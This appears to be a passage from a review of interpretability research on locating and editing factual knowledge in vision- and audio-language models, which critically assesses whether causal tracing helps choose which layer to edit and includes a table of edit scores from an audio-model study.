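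Basu and colleagues also report that editing early MLPs worked better than editing middle or late ones. Hase and colleagues likewise found that the choice of layer matters a great deal on average, but they object that a fact's own trace doesn't help to choose the layer for that fact. Basu and colleagues don't answer this objection, because they don't compare tracing and editing results for each question. That comparison would be difficult even in principle for questions the model answers wrongly, because causal tracing needs a right answer to restore.

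The advantage of early layers may have another explanation. In LLaVA, attention passes information from "this building" to the last position mainly in layers 16 and 17, so an edit at "this building" in a later layer may come too late to affect the answer, wherever the model stores the fact. Ko and colleagues did compare layers with strong and weak traced effects in their unlearning experiments, but they too chose layers from averages over many facts.

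### Editing spoken facts

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to Qwen2-Audio-7B, in which an audio encoder converts speech into vectors for a language model. They converted factual prompts to synthetic speech, located the part of the audio that names the subject, and added noise to it at the start of the encoder. On CounterFact, restoring hidden states had large effects in encoder layers 25 to 31 and in the later layers of the language model.

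They then edited 500 facts. Their overall score combines success on the original prompt, success on paraphrases, and preservation of similar facts. It rose from 29.1 before editing to 71.4 after edits to one encoder layer, 64.1 after edits to one language-model layer, and 77.6 after edits to one layer in each.

To test whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit, they compared edits in the three layers with the largest effects. The layer numbers are in brackets.

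| Where they edited | Largest effect | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, first word of the subject | 71.7 (29) | 73.3 (28) | 73.3 (27) |
| Encoder, last word of the subject | 71.1 (29) | 70.8 (28) | 68.5 (27) |
| Language model, first word of the subject | 51.8 (2) | 32.3 (1) | 51.5 (7) |
| Language model, last word of the subject | 56.5 (12) | 57.6 (10) | 63.9 (8) |

Chung and colleagues conclude that tracing gives useful guidance on where to edit, but the table offers little support for using it to choose layers. The score falls steadily as the effect gets smaller in only one row, and in the last row it rises. They also didn't test layers with small effects or randomly chosen layers, so the comparison can't show whether the traced layers are better than others.

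The success of edits to the encoder is a reason for caution, because such an edit can change how the model responds to a spoken name without removing the fact from the language model. For example, if an edit changed the answer to a spoken question about the capital of France from "Paris" to "Lyon", a typed version of the question would still bypass the encoder, and the unchanged language model would answer it as before.
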